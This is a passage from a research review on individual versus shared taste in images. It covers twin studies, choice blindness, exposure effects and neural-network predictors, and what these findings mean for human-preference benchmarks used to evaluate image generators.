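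Bignardi and colleagues re-analysed the ratings of these 1,547 twins, who had also judged abstract images and scenes. They left out people who rated repeated images inconsistently, which raises all the correlations below. Averaged over the three kinds of image, these were the correlations between two people's ratings:

| | Correlation between ratings |
|---|---|
| Unrelated people | 0.54 |
| Non-identical twins | 0.60 |
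| Identical twins | 0.64 |

Identical twins agreed only slightly more than strangers, and by a rough calculation genes and family contributed little. Non-identical twins share half as much genetic variation as identical twins, so doubling the difference between the correlations for the two kinds of twins gives the genetic part, about 0.08. The rest of the difference between identical twins and strangers, about 0.02, comes from a shared upbringing. That leaves 0.36 for individual experience and noise together. The calculation assumes that identical twins' surroundings are no more alike than those of non-identical twins. If they are more alike, the genetic part is smaller.

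Genes had a larger effect on how typical a person's taste was. Bignardi and colleagues measured typicality by correlating each person's ratings with the average of everyone else's, leaving out the person's twin. Genetic differences explained 33% of the variation in typicality for faces and 36% for scenes. In the best-fitting model for abstract images, genes had no influence and shared environment explained 29% of the variation. The fuller model still allowed for a genetic contribution of up to 37%, so the result is weak evidence that genes play no part.

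How typical a person's taste is differs from what they prefer, because two people can have equally unusual tastes and like opposite images. Germine and colleagues' measure of face preferences was very similar to a measure of typicality. Bignardi and colleagues argue that the earlier estimate of that measure's heritability, 22%, is of little help in explaining why someone likes one face and not another.

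Bignardi and colleagues found that the typicality of people's taste in scenes was related to the typicality of their taste in faces, but they found no reliable relation between faces and abstract images. Genes also explained 26% to 41% of the variation in how generously people rated images overall. In a second sample of twins, the genetic influence remained after the researchers adjusted for each person's ratings of the same faces on a question unrelated to beauty. This supports Hönekopp's view that generous ratings partly reflect a real difference in liking.

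The rater's sex explained little of the variation in the OASIS ratings, and men's and women's average ratings correlated at 0.94. The main exception was photographs of nude couples. Women rated 12 of the 14 more than a point higher than men did.

These studies suggest that individual experience is the most likely main source of private taste, but they don't identify which experiences matter. Even a preference that depends on a chance event in someone's past could be stable enough to predict.

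### How much shared taste to expect in preference benchmarks

The laboratory results can be turned into rough limits on pairwise accuracy. If ratings follow a bell curve and two sets of ratings correlate at c, the chance that both put a random pair of images in the same order is

½ + arcsin(c)/π

For two people, c is simply r, the correlation between their ratings. For one person and a perfect predictor of shared taste, it is the square root of r. For one person and a perfect predictor of that person's stable taste, it is the square root of R, the retest correlation. With the variances that Leder and colleagues reported, the formula gives:

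| | Abstract artworks | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Two people prefer the same image | 56% | 67% |
| Best accuracy with no information about the person | 64% | 75% |
| Best accuracy of a personalised predictor | 83% | 85% |

A predictor that scored 64% on abstract art would look mediocre, but it would have captured everything the raters had in common.

The images in preference benchmarks range from photographic scenes to fantasy illustrations, and they normally depict something that a prompt describes. Most are neither abstract paintings nor plain portraits. Because people can recognise what the images show, we should expect more agreement than for abstract art, but perhaps less than for faces or landscapes when the images resemble artworks.

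Agreement rates in Human Preference Dataset v2 are close to the estimate for faces only when the worst images are excluded. Two people agreed 78.1% of the time on the original test set, well above that estimate, but 65.4% of the time on images from ten better generators. Even the lower figure probably overstates how far people share a taste in the look of an image, because the annotators followed the same instructions and were also judging how well each image fit the prompt.

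Hönekopp's results suggest that preference predictions could become less accurate as image generators improve, even if everyone's taste stays the same. A test set with both failed and excellent images resembles his mixture of the most and least attractive faces, so shared taste dominates. A pair of competent images from the same generator is more like two faces of similar attractiveness. If error was as large for those faces as for his full sets, a predictor with no information about the person could reach only about 61% accuracy on them, while a perfect personalised predictor could reach about 80%. A larger share of the remaining errors would therefore come from private taste.

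## Experiments that shift what people prefer

Some researchers deliberately change the conditions that test-retest studies try to keep the same. For example, they secretly swap the picture someone has chosen, or show some paintings more often than others, and people's preferences often change too. These experiments are the main evidence that people have few settled preferences about images and instead form them when asked. If that is right, preference predictors learn from answers that a slightly different procedure might have reversed.

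### Choice blindness

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the face they found more attractive in each pair. After six of the choices, the experimenter handed over a photograph and asked the person to explain the choice. In three of those trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected face.

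People noticed the swap at the time in 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. Including every trial that people identified afterwards as a possible swap raises the figure to at most 26%. People noticed more often when they had unlimited time to choose, but not when the two faces looked less alike. Of the people who noticed nothing, 84% believed they would have spotted such a swap.

Most people went on to explain a choice they hadn't made. Raters who didn't know which explanations were for swapped faces found them as detailed, emotional and confident as the genuine ones. Some explanations mentioned features that only the swapped-in face had, such as dark hair when the person had chosen a blond woman. Others fitted only the original choice, such as praise for a smile when the face in the person's hand was solemn.

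Other experiments have had similar results. In an earlier computer version by Johansson and colleagues, 20 people chose between abstract patterns and noticed 19% of the swaps. In two more computer versions, which used faces, people noticed 32% and 37%. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* lists versions with sounds, touch, tastes and smells. It also presents evidence from pupil size and behaviour that people covertly detect some swaps, so the 13% may understate how much of their original choice people retain. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that the images also affect how often people notice a swap.

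Choice blindness is good evidence that people often don't know why they prefer an image, but much weaker evidence that their choices are random. Someone who misses a swap because they don't remember which face they chose could still choose the same face if asked again. Johansson and colleagues didn't ask participants to choose again. They had also roughly matched the faces in each pair for attractiveness, so some participants may have been picking between faces they liked equally.

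An invented reason also leaves open what caused the choice. Someone might prefer a face for its symmetry without realising it, and credit the earrings. The image would still explain the preference, and a predictor could learn the rule from many such choices even though nobody could state it. The experiment therefore supports the claim that preferences are groundless in the sense that people may not have acted on the reasons they give, but it doesn't show that preferences are unrelated to the image.

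Presenting people with an option they didn't choose as if they had chosen it can also change what they like. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, cite findings that people's liking for the swapped-in option rises within seconds. In *I Choose, Therefore I Like*, people rated faces and then chose between pairs that supposedly flashed up for about 10 milliseconds, too briefly for a real comparison. When they rated the faces again, these arbitrary choices had produced a preference. Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *The right face at the wrong place*, found that people confidently rejected a face they had wanted if they reached it through an incorrect action, and that this also changed their later preferences.

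These results are stronger evidence that people make up preferences on the spot, because an accident influenced which face they liked. But the influence was predictable, since knowing which face a person believed they had chosen helped predict which one they would like.

### Repeated exposure

People often come to like things more after seeing them several times, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect. The psychologist James Cutting applied this idea to paintings in 2003. He concluded that exposure strongly influences which works belong to the artistic canon, according to *How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?* (Meskin, Moore and colleagues, 2013).

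Cutting put together 66 pairs of Impressionist works, with both works in a pair by the same artist and on similar subjects, and counted how often each work appeared in the books of Cornell University's libraries. When 166 students chose between the works in each pair, they preferred the more frequently reproduced one 59% of the time, although they said they recognised fewer than 3% of the images.

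Publishers may reproduce better paintings more often, so Cutting varied the exposure himself. Over 21 classes, he showed the rarer work in each of 51 pairs four times and the better-known one once, for about two seconds each time. At least 12 days after the last showing, 116 students chose between the works in each pair. They preferred the better-known work 48% of the time, while the earlier students had preferred it 57% of the time for the same pairs. This is a large effect for three extra showings, though the two groups were from different years.

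The results support the claim that preferences are partly groundless, since chance may determine which of two similar works publishers reproduce more often. But they are also consistent with preferences being shared and related to the image. Across 25 pairs, the choices of the students and of an older group of academics correlated at 0.84. Cutting also tested 63 children, who had seen little art and showed no preference for the better-known works. But children of different ages tended to like the same paintings, apparently those with brighter colours.

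Meskin and colleagues tested whether exposure also makes people like bad art. They used paintings by John Everett Millais, a respected Victorian artist, and Thomas Kinkade, whose work critics have dismissed as kitsch. According to the University of Leeds' *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it*, an announcement of the results, more than 100 students took part. One group saw the paintings during classes, some once and others four or five times, while a control group did not. Exposure made people like Kinkade's paintings less. The announcement says it made them like Millais's more, but Meskin and colleagues' own summary says only that liking for Millais's didn't fall.

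The researchers argue that artistic quality affects how people respond to exposure. But they used one artist to represent good art and one to represent bad art, so any other difference between the two could explain the result. They also propose using exposure as a rough test of quality, which risks circular reasoning. When choosing bad art for a follow-up, they considered paintings by Armen Eloyan but dropped them after starting to like them, because by their test bad art should have become less appealing. Choosing works this way makes the expected result more likely.

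Mrkva and Van Boven (2020), in *Salience Theory of Mere Exposure*, argue that repeated exposure makes something stand out from its competitors regardless of its quality, and that this makes reactions to it more extreme as well as more favourable. On this account, someone mildly irritated by Kinkade's paintings could find them more irritating each time they see them.

Other attempts to make people like art more by showing it to them repeatedly have failed. In *The Roles of Implicit and Explicit Memory on Aesthetic Experiences*, Smith (2025) ran several experiments with abstract paintings. In a pilot, 87 people saw 32 of 64 paintings three times each, then rated all 64. Overall, repetition didn't increase liking, and it made people rate the paintings as less moving.

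Smith cites meta-analyses in which repeated exposure raised liking by an average of 0.22 standard deviations for Chinese characters and 0.41 for polygons, but says that artworks seem to resist the effect. If ratings follow a bell curve, a repeated item would be rated above a new one in about 56% to 61% of random pairs at those effect sizes. Simply Psychology's *Mere Exposure Effect* describes a 2017 meta-analysis of 268 curves in which liking rose with exposure, peaked and then fell.

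Smith also tried to make paintings more moving by linking them to people's lives. When a painting spontaneously reminded someone of a personal memory, they rated it nearly one point more moving on a five-point scale than paintings that didn't. But when Smith required 22 people to find a memory for each of 32 paintings, their ratings were only slightly higher than other participants' ratings of paintings that had evoked no memory. This suggests that some reactions depend on associations people already have, which an experimenter can't easily create on request.

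### Images seen just before

A rating can also depend on the images that came before. In *Beauty in abstract paintings*, Mallon, Redies and Hayn-Leichsenring (2014) had 50 people rate 150 abstract paintings from 1 (most beautiful) to 4 (least beautiful), then sorted the participants into seven groups with similar tastes. About five weeks later, 42 of them returned. They looked repeatedly at the 15 paintings their group had found most beautiful, then rated 60 that the group had found average. They also did this with the 15 least beautiful paintings, which half of the participants saw first.

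People found the same 60 paintings less beautiful after seeing beautiful paintings than after seeing the least beautiful ones. The average ratings were 2.84 and 2.68, on a scale where lower numbers mean more beautiful. The difference of 0.16 is about a tenth of the gap between the most and least popular of the original 150 paintings, which averaged 1.92 and 3.60.

Six of the seven groups showed this contrast effect. The seventh showed the opposite, and Mallon and colleagues couldn't explain why. Their main statistical test treated the paintings as the sample, so it is stronger evidence that the effect generalises to other paintings than that it generalises to other people.

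Mallon and colleagues acknowledge that participants may also have changed how they used the scale without any change in how the paintings looked to them. In either case, contrast can change a choice between two paintings only if it affects one more than the other. The experiment therefore shows that ratings depend partly on something other than the image, but not that choices do.

### Labels and settings

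A label can change people's opinion of a picture. In *Modulation of aesthetic value by semantic context* (2009), Kirk, Skov and colleagues told people that some abstract images came from an art gallery and that others were computer-generated. People rated the images with the gallery label higher.

Brieber, Leder and Nadal compared original artworks with reproductions, in a museum and in a laboratory, and found that neither setting nor authenticity made a difference. In a later replication with improved methods, people liked the works more in the museum, but authenticity still had no effect. The style of the art had a large influence regardless of setting or authenticity.

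Labels and settings affect what people prefer, which supports the claim that preferences depend partly on things other than the image. But these effects are regular, so a model could account for them if it were given the label or setting along with the picture.

### Coherent arbitrariness

In one of Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec's experiments on "coherent arbitrariness", 55 business students considered six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. They said whether they would buy each product for a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then gave the most they would pay. The fifth of students with the highest numbers would pay an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, while the fifth with the lowest numbers would pay $16.

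Yet more than 95% of the students offered more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball, and more for a highly rated wine than for a lesser one. The irrelevant number affected the general level of their offers, but the differences between offers still made sense. The size of the effect is in doubt, however, because Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, found it to be only very weak for common goods.

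These experiments were about prices, not images, but image ratings might work similarly. Someone rating a picture from bad to excellent must decide what counts as good, just as a buyer must decide what a keyboard is worth in dollars. An irrelevant number, or the first few pictures, could set that standard, and later ratings would then be consistent with it.

Choices between two images should be less vulnerable to accidental influences than prices are. A student would prefer the keyboard to the trackball whether the keyboard seemed worth $16 or $56. An accident would affect the choice only if it favoured one image over the other. For example, a person's first experience of art might make one style their standard for all later pictures, and their taste would then be consistent but arbitrary. The pricing experiments didn't test for such a lasting effect.

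### Are constructed preferences arbitrary?

People can construct an answer each time and still be consistent. Someone who multiplies 17 by 24 from scratch gets 408 every time. A person might likewise have no stored opinion of a painting but reach the same verdict whenever they see it, because the picture and their own associations haven't changed. High retest correlations don't rule out construction, but they show that construction often leads to the same result.

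They are also compatible with the shifts in these experiments. Suppose that chance decided, each time people rated a painting, whether they had just seen beautiful or unattractive ones. Going by Mallon and colleagues' results, the painting's average rating would move up or down by 0.08. The standard deviation of the 150 paintings' average ratings was 0.37, so if nothing else changed, the averages from two sessions would still correlate at about

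0.37² / (0.37² + 0.08²) = 0.96

Individuals' preferences may shift by more than the average, and in different directions. But in Leder and colleagues' experiment, women's ratings of abstract art correlated at 0.71 with their ratings a week later, which limits how much chance influences that differed between the sessions could have affected them.

An effect with a known direction is systematic. A program given a record of which paintings Cutting had shown in class could have predicted his students' choices better than one given only the images. Such effects would make preferences unpredictable only if the relevant circumstances were unknown or varied at random.

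The experiments also mostly tested weak preferences. Johansson and colleagues matched their faces for attractiveness, Cutting paired similar works by the same artist, and Mallon and colleagues had people rate average paintings. A small influence can change a close choice. In the Bradley-Terry model, the drop from 57% to 48% in Cutting's experiment corresponds to a change of about 0.36 in the difference between two scores. A change of that size would turn an even split into 59 to 41, but it would lower a 94% preference, like the one for the most liked painting over the least liked in Kattner and Gast's experiment, only to 92%.

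This calculation assumes that exposure has the same effect on strong preferences as on weak ones, which Cutting didn't test. If it does, such accidents will matter more as image generators improve and more of the choices become close.

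## Which properties of an image predict that people will like it

Separate groups of people give the same photographs similar average ratings. Exposure, labels and the images someone has just seen can all shift what they like, but they don't explain this agreement, so something in the photographs must be responsible. Some researchers use a neural network to take thousands of measurements of each photograph, then test how well those measurements predict ratings. This is the better way to find out how much of people's liking is predictable, but the researchers don't know what each measurement represents. Others start with a short list of named properties, such as contrast or symmetry, which is better for finding out what liking depends on.

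### Networks with no training on feelings

*The perceptual primacy of feeling* (Conwell, Graham and colleagues, 2025) tested 180 neural networks on the 900 OASIS photographs and on 562 images of faces, landscapes, artworks and buildings from Vessel's experiments. Most of the networks had learned to recognise objects or do other visual tasks, not to predict how people feel about an image.

Such a network processes an image in steps called layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers. Conwell and colleagues left the networks unchanged and used these numbers to predict each image's average rating with a linear regression, which multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results.

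With thousands of numbers per image and only 900 images, a regression can reproduce the ratings it was fitted to without being able to predict new ones. The researchers therefore used leave-one-out testing. They fitted the weights to 899 photographs, predicted the rating of the remaining one, and repeated this for each photograph. Then they correlated the predictions with the actual average ratings.

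Even a perfect predictor would fall slightly short of a correlation of 1, because average ratings contain some noise. To allow for this, Conwell and colleagues calculated

explainable variance explained = (correlation with the average ratings)² / (split-half reliability)²

Across 72 object-recognition networks, the predictions of beauty for the OASIS photographs correlated with average human ratings at 0.746. These averages had a reliability of 0.989, so the networks explained 0.746² / 0.989², or 57%, of the explainable variance. The figure for Vessel's images was 61%, but this is probably too high. A perfect prediction would correlate with the measured averages at the square root of their reliability, so the squared correlation should be divided by the reliability, not its square. This correction barely changes the OASIS figure, but it lowers the figure for Vessel's images, where the reliability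 was 0.862, to about 52%.

The best purely visual network, trained on 14 million images, explained 73% on average across ratings of beauty, valence (how pleasant an image feels) and arousal (how stirring it is).

Training greatly improved the networks' predictions, and each of the 72 predicted ratings better than an untrained copy of itself with random settings. The last layers predicted ratings much better than the first, with correlations about 0.42 higher on average. Early layers represent simple things like line segments and local colour contrasts, while later ones represent whole objects and scenes. Average liking therefore seems to depend heavily on what an image shows and how its parts fit together. Networks trained without category labels did equally well, so learning the names of objects wasn't necessary.

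CLIP, the network that Kirstain and colleagues turned into PickScore, did better still. Its best version explained 87% of the explainable variance, which may be why PickScore needed so little extra training. CLIP learned from 400 million images with captions, and a caption like "a picture of a beautiful sunset" directly links an image to a human reaction. But when Conwell and colleagues compared networks trained on the same images, learning from images with captions rather than images alone added only four or five percentage points for two sizes of network and nothing for a third. Much of CLIP's advantage may therefore come from the number and variety of its images.

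### What the averages leave out

The typical object-recognition network came closer to the average beauty ratings of the OASIS photographs than 74% of the raters did. For Vessel's images, it came closer than every rater did. A person's ratings contain private taste and noise, which mostly cancel out in an average, so these results don't mean that the networks understand beauty better than people do. The same caution applies to PickScore's supposedly superhuman accuracy.

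Because the ratings are averaged, the 57% also overstates how well the network predicts one person's taste. Shared taste accounts for only about 40% of the variance in one person's beauty ratings of OASIS photographs, after adjusting for how generously each person rates. A network that explains 57% of the shared part therefore explains about 23% of the variance in that person's ratings. If ratings follow a bell curve, the network would put 77% of random pairs of photographs in the same order as the average ratings do, but only about 66% in the same order as a particular person does. Knowing the averages perfectly would raise the second figure only to 72%.

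Conwell and colleagues also fitted a separate regression to each person's ratings of about 225 photographs. The predictions correlated with people's actual ratings at 0.43 on average, ranging from −0.08 to 0.67 across people. The crowd's average ratings would have predicted them better, with a correlation of about 0.64. (The paper lists 0.643 for valence and 0.752 for beauty, but it seems to have swapped them, because its other results only make sense the other way round.) Since 225 ratings are very few for fitting thousands of weights, the low accuracy doesn't show that people's remaining preferences are unpredictable.

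People whose ratings were closer to the average were easier to predict. This could be because the networks represent common tastes better than unusual ones, or because some people rated carelessly, which would make their ratings less typical and harder to predict. Each person rated the photographs only once, so the data can't show how consistent each person's ratings were.

The networks' predictions correlated with average ratings at 0.88 for faces but only 0.45 for art. People agree less about art, so there is less shared taste to predict and the averages are noisier.

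### Paintings as a sum of named features

A regression with thousands of unnamed inputs can't tell us whether people like bright colours. Iigaya, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Aesthetic preference for art emerges from a weighted integration*, used a much simpler model with 13 features:

liking = w₁ × feature₁ + w₂ × feature₂ + … + w₁₃ × feature₁₃

Each painting has a fixed value for every feature, but the weight on each feature varies from person to person. For example, a person's weight on brightness contrast is large and positive if they like high-contrast paintings and negative if they dislike them.

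Nine of the features were low-level features that a computer can measure, such as brightness contrast, blur and the size of the largest region. The other four were high-level features, for which thirteen people with experience of art judged how concrete or abstract each painting was, how dynamic or still, how warm or cold, and whether its emotional tone was positive or negative. Emotional tone is different from liking, because people can love a painting as bleak as Edvard Munch's *The Scream*.

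Seven people each rated about 1,000 paintings in the laboratory, and 1,359 others each rated about 60 online. For all seven laboratory participants, the model predicted ratings of new paintings better than chance, whether its weights came from that person's own ratings, the other six people's or the online raters'. It also predicted differences in liking between paintings of the same genre, so it captured more than a general preference for impressionism over cubism.

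In *Neural mechanisms underlying the hierarchical construction of perceived aesthetic value* (2023), the same group had six more people each rate 1,000 paintings while in a brain scanner. The model again predicted every person's ratings, and an object-recognition network retrained on ratings was about as accurate.

According to Vessel, the features explained about 20% of the variance in ratings, and the network 16.4%. A model that explains 20% of the variance has a correlation of about 0.45 with the ratings, and would put roughly 65% of random pairs in the right order. Caltech's *Computers Predict People's Tastes in Art*, an announcement of the earlier results, is therefore too generous in claiming that a simple program can "accurately predict" which paintings a person will like.

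Vessel adds that no model could do much better using only shared taste in art. If so, knowing more about the paintings would help little without also knowing more about the viewer. Nobody in these experiments rated a painting twice, so we can't tell how much of the remaining 80% was noise. If the participants were as consistent as the women who rated abstract art for Leder and colleagues, about 70% of the variance was repeatable, and the model explained less than a third of it. The neuroscientist John O'Doherty, who led the research, suggests that the rest may depend on a painting's meaning and the viewer's past experiences.

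Some differences between people fit the model. When Iigaya and colleagues estimated how much weight each online rater gave to different image properties, they found three groups. The largest, with 78% of people, seemed to prefer concrete images such as scenery. Another 15% preferred abstract paintings and had a large negative weight on concreteness, and 7% strongly preferred dynamic images such as cubist ones. The percentages are uncertain, because each person's weights came from only about 60 ratings. But the result shows how individual tastes can differ and still follow rules, with two people responding to the same property of a painting in opposite ways.

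### Whether the same properties matter everywhere

Some models fitted to one kind of image also predict liking for another, as we would expect if people liked images for a few universal reasons. Iigaya and colleagues fitted a model that used only low-level features to 382 people's ratings of 716 photographs, and it predicted other people's liking for paintings better than chance. A model fitted to paintings also worked on photographs, though less well.

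*Visual features explain dynamic aesthetic experiences across distinct movie content* measured 12 properties of film frames, including colour, symmetry and motion, and used them to predict ratings from 37 viewers of the nature film *Home* and 30 viewers of the painted film *Loving Vincent*. Models fitted to either film also predicted ratings of the other, even though different people had watched it. Colour contributed most to these predictions. Viewers tended to prefer colourful images, and greens and blues to reds and yellows.

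The effect of other properties depended on the film. Images in *Home* were more appealing when their parts resembled each other and combined well into a whole, but these properties had the opposite effect in *Loving Vincent*. The researchers suggest that people may look at art more reflectively and enjoy images that take more effort. But they measured these properties with a neural network trained on photographs, which may not represent painted scenes properly.

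Properties that predict liking for one kind of image may not predict it for another. *Item Features Interact With Item Category in Their Influence on Preferences* reports that people preferred more saturated colours in faces but not in fractals or snacks. When Conwell and colleagues fitted regressions to one set of landscapes, the predictions for landscapes in the other set correlated with the actual average ratings at 0.45 to 0.47. Regressions fitted to faces barely predicted ratings of the OASIS photographs, with a correlation of 0.06.

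Some researchers have proposed that people find images beautiful when their brains can process them easily. Dibot, Tieo and colleagues (2023), in *Sparsity in an artificial neural network predicts beauty*, tested a version of this idea by measuring how sparse a network's response to each image was. In a sparse response, a few units are very active and the rest are barely active, which is an efficient way to represent an image. Sparsity across all the layers explained between 14% and 28% of the variance in beauty scores for four sets of faces and paintings. But beautiful images produced sparser responses in some layers and less sparse responses in others. The results therefore support a link between beauty and how images are processed, but not the simple rule that images are more beautiful when they are easier to process.

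Studying infants can help show whether people like properties such as contrast only because they have learned what counts as good art. In *Chromatic and spatial image statistics predict infants' visual preferences* (2023), McAdams, Chambers and colleagues showed pairs of van Gogh landscapes to 24 infants, aged about four to nine months, and 20 adults. They timed how long the infants looked at each painting and asked the adults to tap the more pleasant one in each pair. Infants tended to look longer at the paintings the adults preferred, with a correlation of 0.35 across the 40 paintings. Both groups favoured paintings with more variation in brightness and colour saturation.

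This is some evidence that a small part of adults' taste begins before anyone could have taught them artistic conventions. The evidence is weak because, with only 40 paintings, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.60. Infants also look longer at things for reasons other than liking, such as novelty or visibility. The groups also differed in how they responded to color. Adults preferred paintings with more green in them, while the amount of green made no clear difference to infants.

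McAdams and colleagues also report that a combination of image statistics explained 70.5% of the variance in infants' looking and 63.4% of the variance in adults' choices. These figures measure how well the model fitted the 40 paintings it was built from, not how well it predicted new ones, so they aren't comparable to those of Conwell and colleagues. When McAdams and colleagues shuffled the scores randomly among the paintings, the same procedure still explained 24% of the variance on average, and sometimes more than 50%. The real figures were higher than those from all 10,000 shuffles, so the relationship is unlikely to be due to chance, but the model would probably do considerably worse on other paintings.

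### What people look for in generated images

Generated images can have faults that photographs and paintings don't, such as deformed hands or the absence of objects the prompt asked for. *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson, 2025) studied how these faults relate to people's overall preferences. More than 40 AI researchers compared pairs of images from open generators, including several versions of Stable Diffusion. For each pair, they said which image was better overall and on six attributes. Language models that can process images answered the same questions. The table shows how closely GPT-4o's answers correlated with people's.

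| Attribute | What the raters compared | Correlation between GPT-4o and people |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Whether the things named in the prompt are there | 0.50 |
| Composition | The location and number of things | 0.47 |
| Anatomy | Deformed or missing parts | 0.40 |
| Aesthetics | Which image looks better | 0.38 |
| Artefacts | Stray sparkles or unfinished areas | 0.35 |
| Style | Stylistic and colour details | 0.34 |
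| Overall | Which image is better | 0.46 |

GPT-4o matched people's judgements best on the two attributes that anyone can check against the prompt. This may be because language models are good at recognising objects, or because people agree more about objects than about looks. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, because only one person judged each pair.

People's overall preferences correlated strongly with every attribute except objects, and especially with aesthetics. People may still mind if an image leaves out what they asked for. If both images in most pairs contained the right objects, this attribute could rarely have decided the choice. Composition, which did correlate strongly, is also part of following the prompt. The correlations don't show what caused the preferences, since someone who already liked an image may have rated its style and anatomy more highly.

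The language models' answers differed from people's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's overall preferences correlated strongly with whether the right objects were present, and GPT-4o's judgments of the separate attributes hardly correlated with each other. A model can therefore predict people's choices fairly well while relying on different properties than people do.

Parthasarathy and colleagues found a clear example in a separate test of judging whether a computer-generated human body was anatomically possible. A person was right 78% of the time, but none of the five leading language models scored above 52%, and guessing would give 50%. The models often rejected normal poses such as running or kicking a ball. They all date from 2024, so current models may do much better.

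### Defects and taste

Some of the choices in ImageReward's data and in *Multimodal RewardBench 2* were about deformed bodies or missing objects. People who like completely different styles can still agree on these choices, so including them can raise a benchmark's agreement rate and its predictors' accuracy.

A program that only detects obvious defects can predict people's choices nearly as well as the best possible predictor, without having learned anything about taste. Suppose only one image has an obvious defect in 40% of pairs, and 95% of people choose the other image. In the remaining pairs, neither image has one, and people split 60/40. Two people will then agree on about 67% of all pairs, but on only 52% of the pairs without defects. The best possible predictor will match 74% of choices, while a program that detects defects and guesses randomly on the other pairs will match 68%.

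These numbers are invented, but they fit Wu and colleagues' finding that agreement fell to 65.4% when all the images came from better generators.

Everyday photographs give a rough idea of how much agreement would remain without such faults, because they have no prompts or generation errors. Two people's beauty ratings of the OASIS photographs correlate at about 0.40, which means they would put about 63% of random pairs in the same order. This is close to the 65.4% agreement for better generated images, but the photographs vary more in subject than images for the same prompt, which may make agreement easier.

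A more direct test would have several people judge each pair of generated images and record any defects or departures from the prompt, as Parthasarathy and colleagues had one person do. Researchers could then separately measure how often people agree on pairs in which neither image has such a fault. If people still agreed more often than chance, neither defects nor prompt-following could explain the agreement.

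## Predicting what one person will prefer

A predictor that gives the same answer for everyone can do well because people share some tastes, or because one of the images has an obvious defect. But when two people make opposite choices between the same two images, such a predictor is right about one person and wrong about the other, so it scores exactly 50% on these pairs. Doing better requires information about the people, which makes conflicting pairs the clearest test of whether disagreement about images is systematic.

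Even perfect knowledge of everyone's taste wouldn't produce a score of 100% on this test, because people with the same taste sometimes make opposite choices by accident. If ratings follow a bell curve, the variances that Leder and colleagues measured imply a maximum score on conflicting pairs of about 79% for abstract artworks and 74% for faces. The maximum is lower for faces because private taste in faces is weaker relative to noise.

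The test also requires that each image in a pair be chosen equally often. If three people judge a pair and split two to one, a predictor that names the more popular image matches two of the three choices without any information about the people.

### Datasets that identify the raters

To study private taste, researchers need many ratings from each person and several people's ratings of each image. Three datasets of photographs and artworks provide both. The figures come from a list that Maerten and colleagues compiled.

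| | Images | Raters | Ratings per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLICKR-AES (2017) | About 40,000 photographs | 210 | 5 |
| PARA (2022) | 31,220 photographs | 438 | About 25 |
| LAPIS (2025) | 11,723 artworks | 552 | About 24 |

*Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment with Rich Attributes* (2022) describes the PARA dataset, which also includes its raters' personality traits. The LAPIS dataset gives its raters' age, gender, nationality, education and interest in art. *On the Role of Individual Differences in Current Approaches* (Chen, Strafforello and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers usually train a predictor on average ratings first and then adapt it to one person.

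LAPIS contains clear evidence of consistent private taste. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (2026) attributes 62% of the variance in LAPIS ratings to a mix of private taste and noise. Some of this is certainly taste. The study calculated how much higher each person rated abstract art than figurative art, separately for each half of the artworks, and the two results correlated at 0.96 across people. Harshness can't explain this correlation, because a harsh rater gives low marks to both kinds of art. But people rated each work only once, so the result shows that their preference was consistent across works, not over months.

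### "Correct for whom?"

A predictor of average ratings may suit some people better than others. Goree, Khoo and Crandall (2023), in *Correct for Whom?*, connected this to a dispute in philosophy. One view, which they trace to Immanuel Kant, is that people disagree about beauty because of their personal interests. If so, average ratings should suit everyone about equally well, and facts about the people and images should predict the exceptions. Feminist critics reply that supposedly universal standards reflect the people who set them, so averages should suit some people much better than others.

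Goree and colleagues had 165 people compare 16,548 pairs of photographs from AADB, an older dataset with average ratings. Each person judged 20 pairs that everyone saw and about 80 that nobody else saw. For each pair, they chose the photograph they enjoyed more, or said that they enjoyed both, enjoyed neither or found the two too different to compare.

The old average ratings matched only 42.7% of the answers, while guessing among the three possible outcomes (left, right or no preference) would match about 33%. The figure for individuals ranged from 29% to 57.5%. Goree and colleagues concluded that the averages represent some people's tastes significantly better than others'. But with only 80 pairs per person, each person's figure has a sampling error of about 5.5 points. If the averages had suited everyone equally well, luck alone would have produced a range of about 28% to 57% among 165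 people, so the observed spread is very weak evidence for their conclusion.

Their test of personalisation is more informative. They adapted a predictor trained on FLICKR-AES to each person using the 20 common pairs. Average accuracy hardly changed, but the standard deviation across people doubled from 6.5 to 12.9 points, far more than sampling error can explain. Adapting the predictor evidently made it more accurate for some people and less accurate for others.

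Goree and colleagues also tried to predict when a person would disagree with the old ratings. Age, gender, race, education, first language, 11 aesthetic attributes and the objects in the photographs together explained only 2.3% of the variation, and none of the demographic factors was significant. This doesn't show that the disagreements were random. One participant reported always picking the dogs, a rule that a predictor could easily learn from enough of that person's choices but not from their demographics.

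### PAMELA

Maerten and colleagues released the PAMELA dataset in 2026 for personalised prediction on generated images. It has about 70,000 ratings of 5,077 images from the generators Flux 2 and Nano Banana, with 15 raters per image. The images include paintings, fashion, product photographs and film-like scenes. Maerten and colleagues chose recent generators to limit visible defects, so less of the agreement between raters should come from people rejecting failed images.

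Their predictor combines numerical descriptions of the image and prompt with the rater's demographics and a few facts about the image, such as its style. For each known user, it also learns a code, a list of numbers that training adjusts to fit that person's ratings. The researchers trained it on PAMELA, PARA and LAPIS together.

A new user has no code, so the program constructs one from a few ratings:

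1. The user rates 15 images, and the program averages their numerical descriptions, giving more weight to images with higher ratings.
2. It compares this average with those of the known users and finds the five most similar people.
3. It mixes those five people's codes, with the most similar people counting most.

For 27 new users, the predictor picked the image with the higher rating in 66.3% of pairs. HPSv3, which makes the same prediction for every user, did so in 64.3%, ImageReward in 59.8% and LAION's aesthetics predictor in 51.1%.

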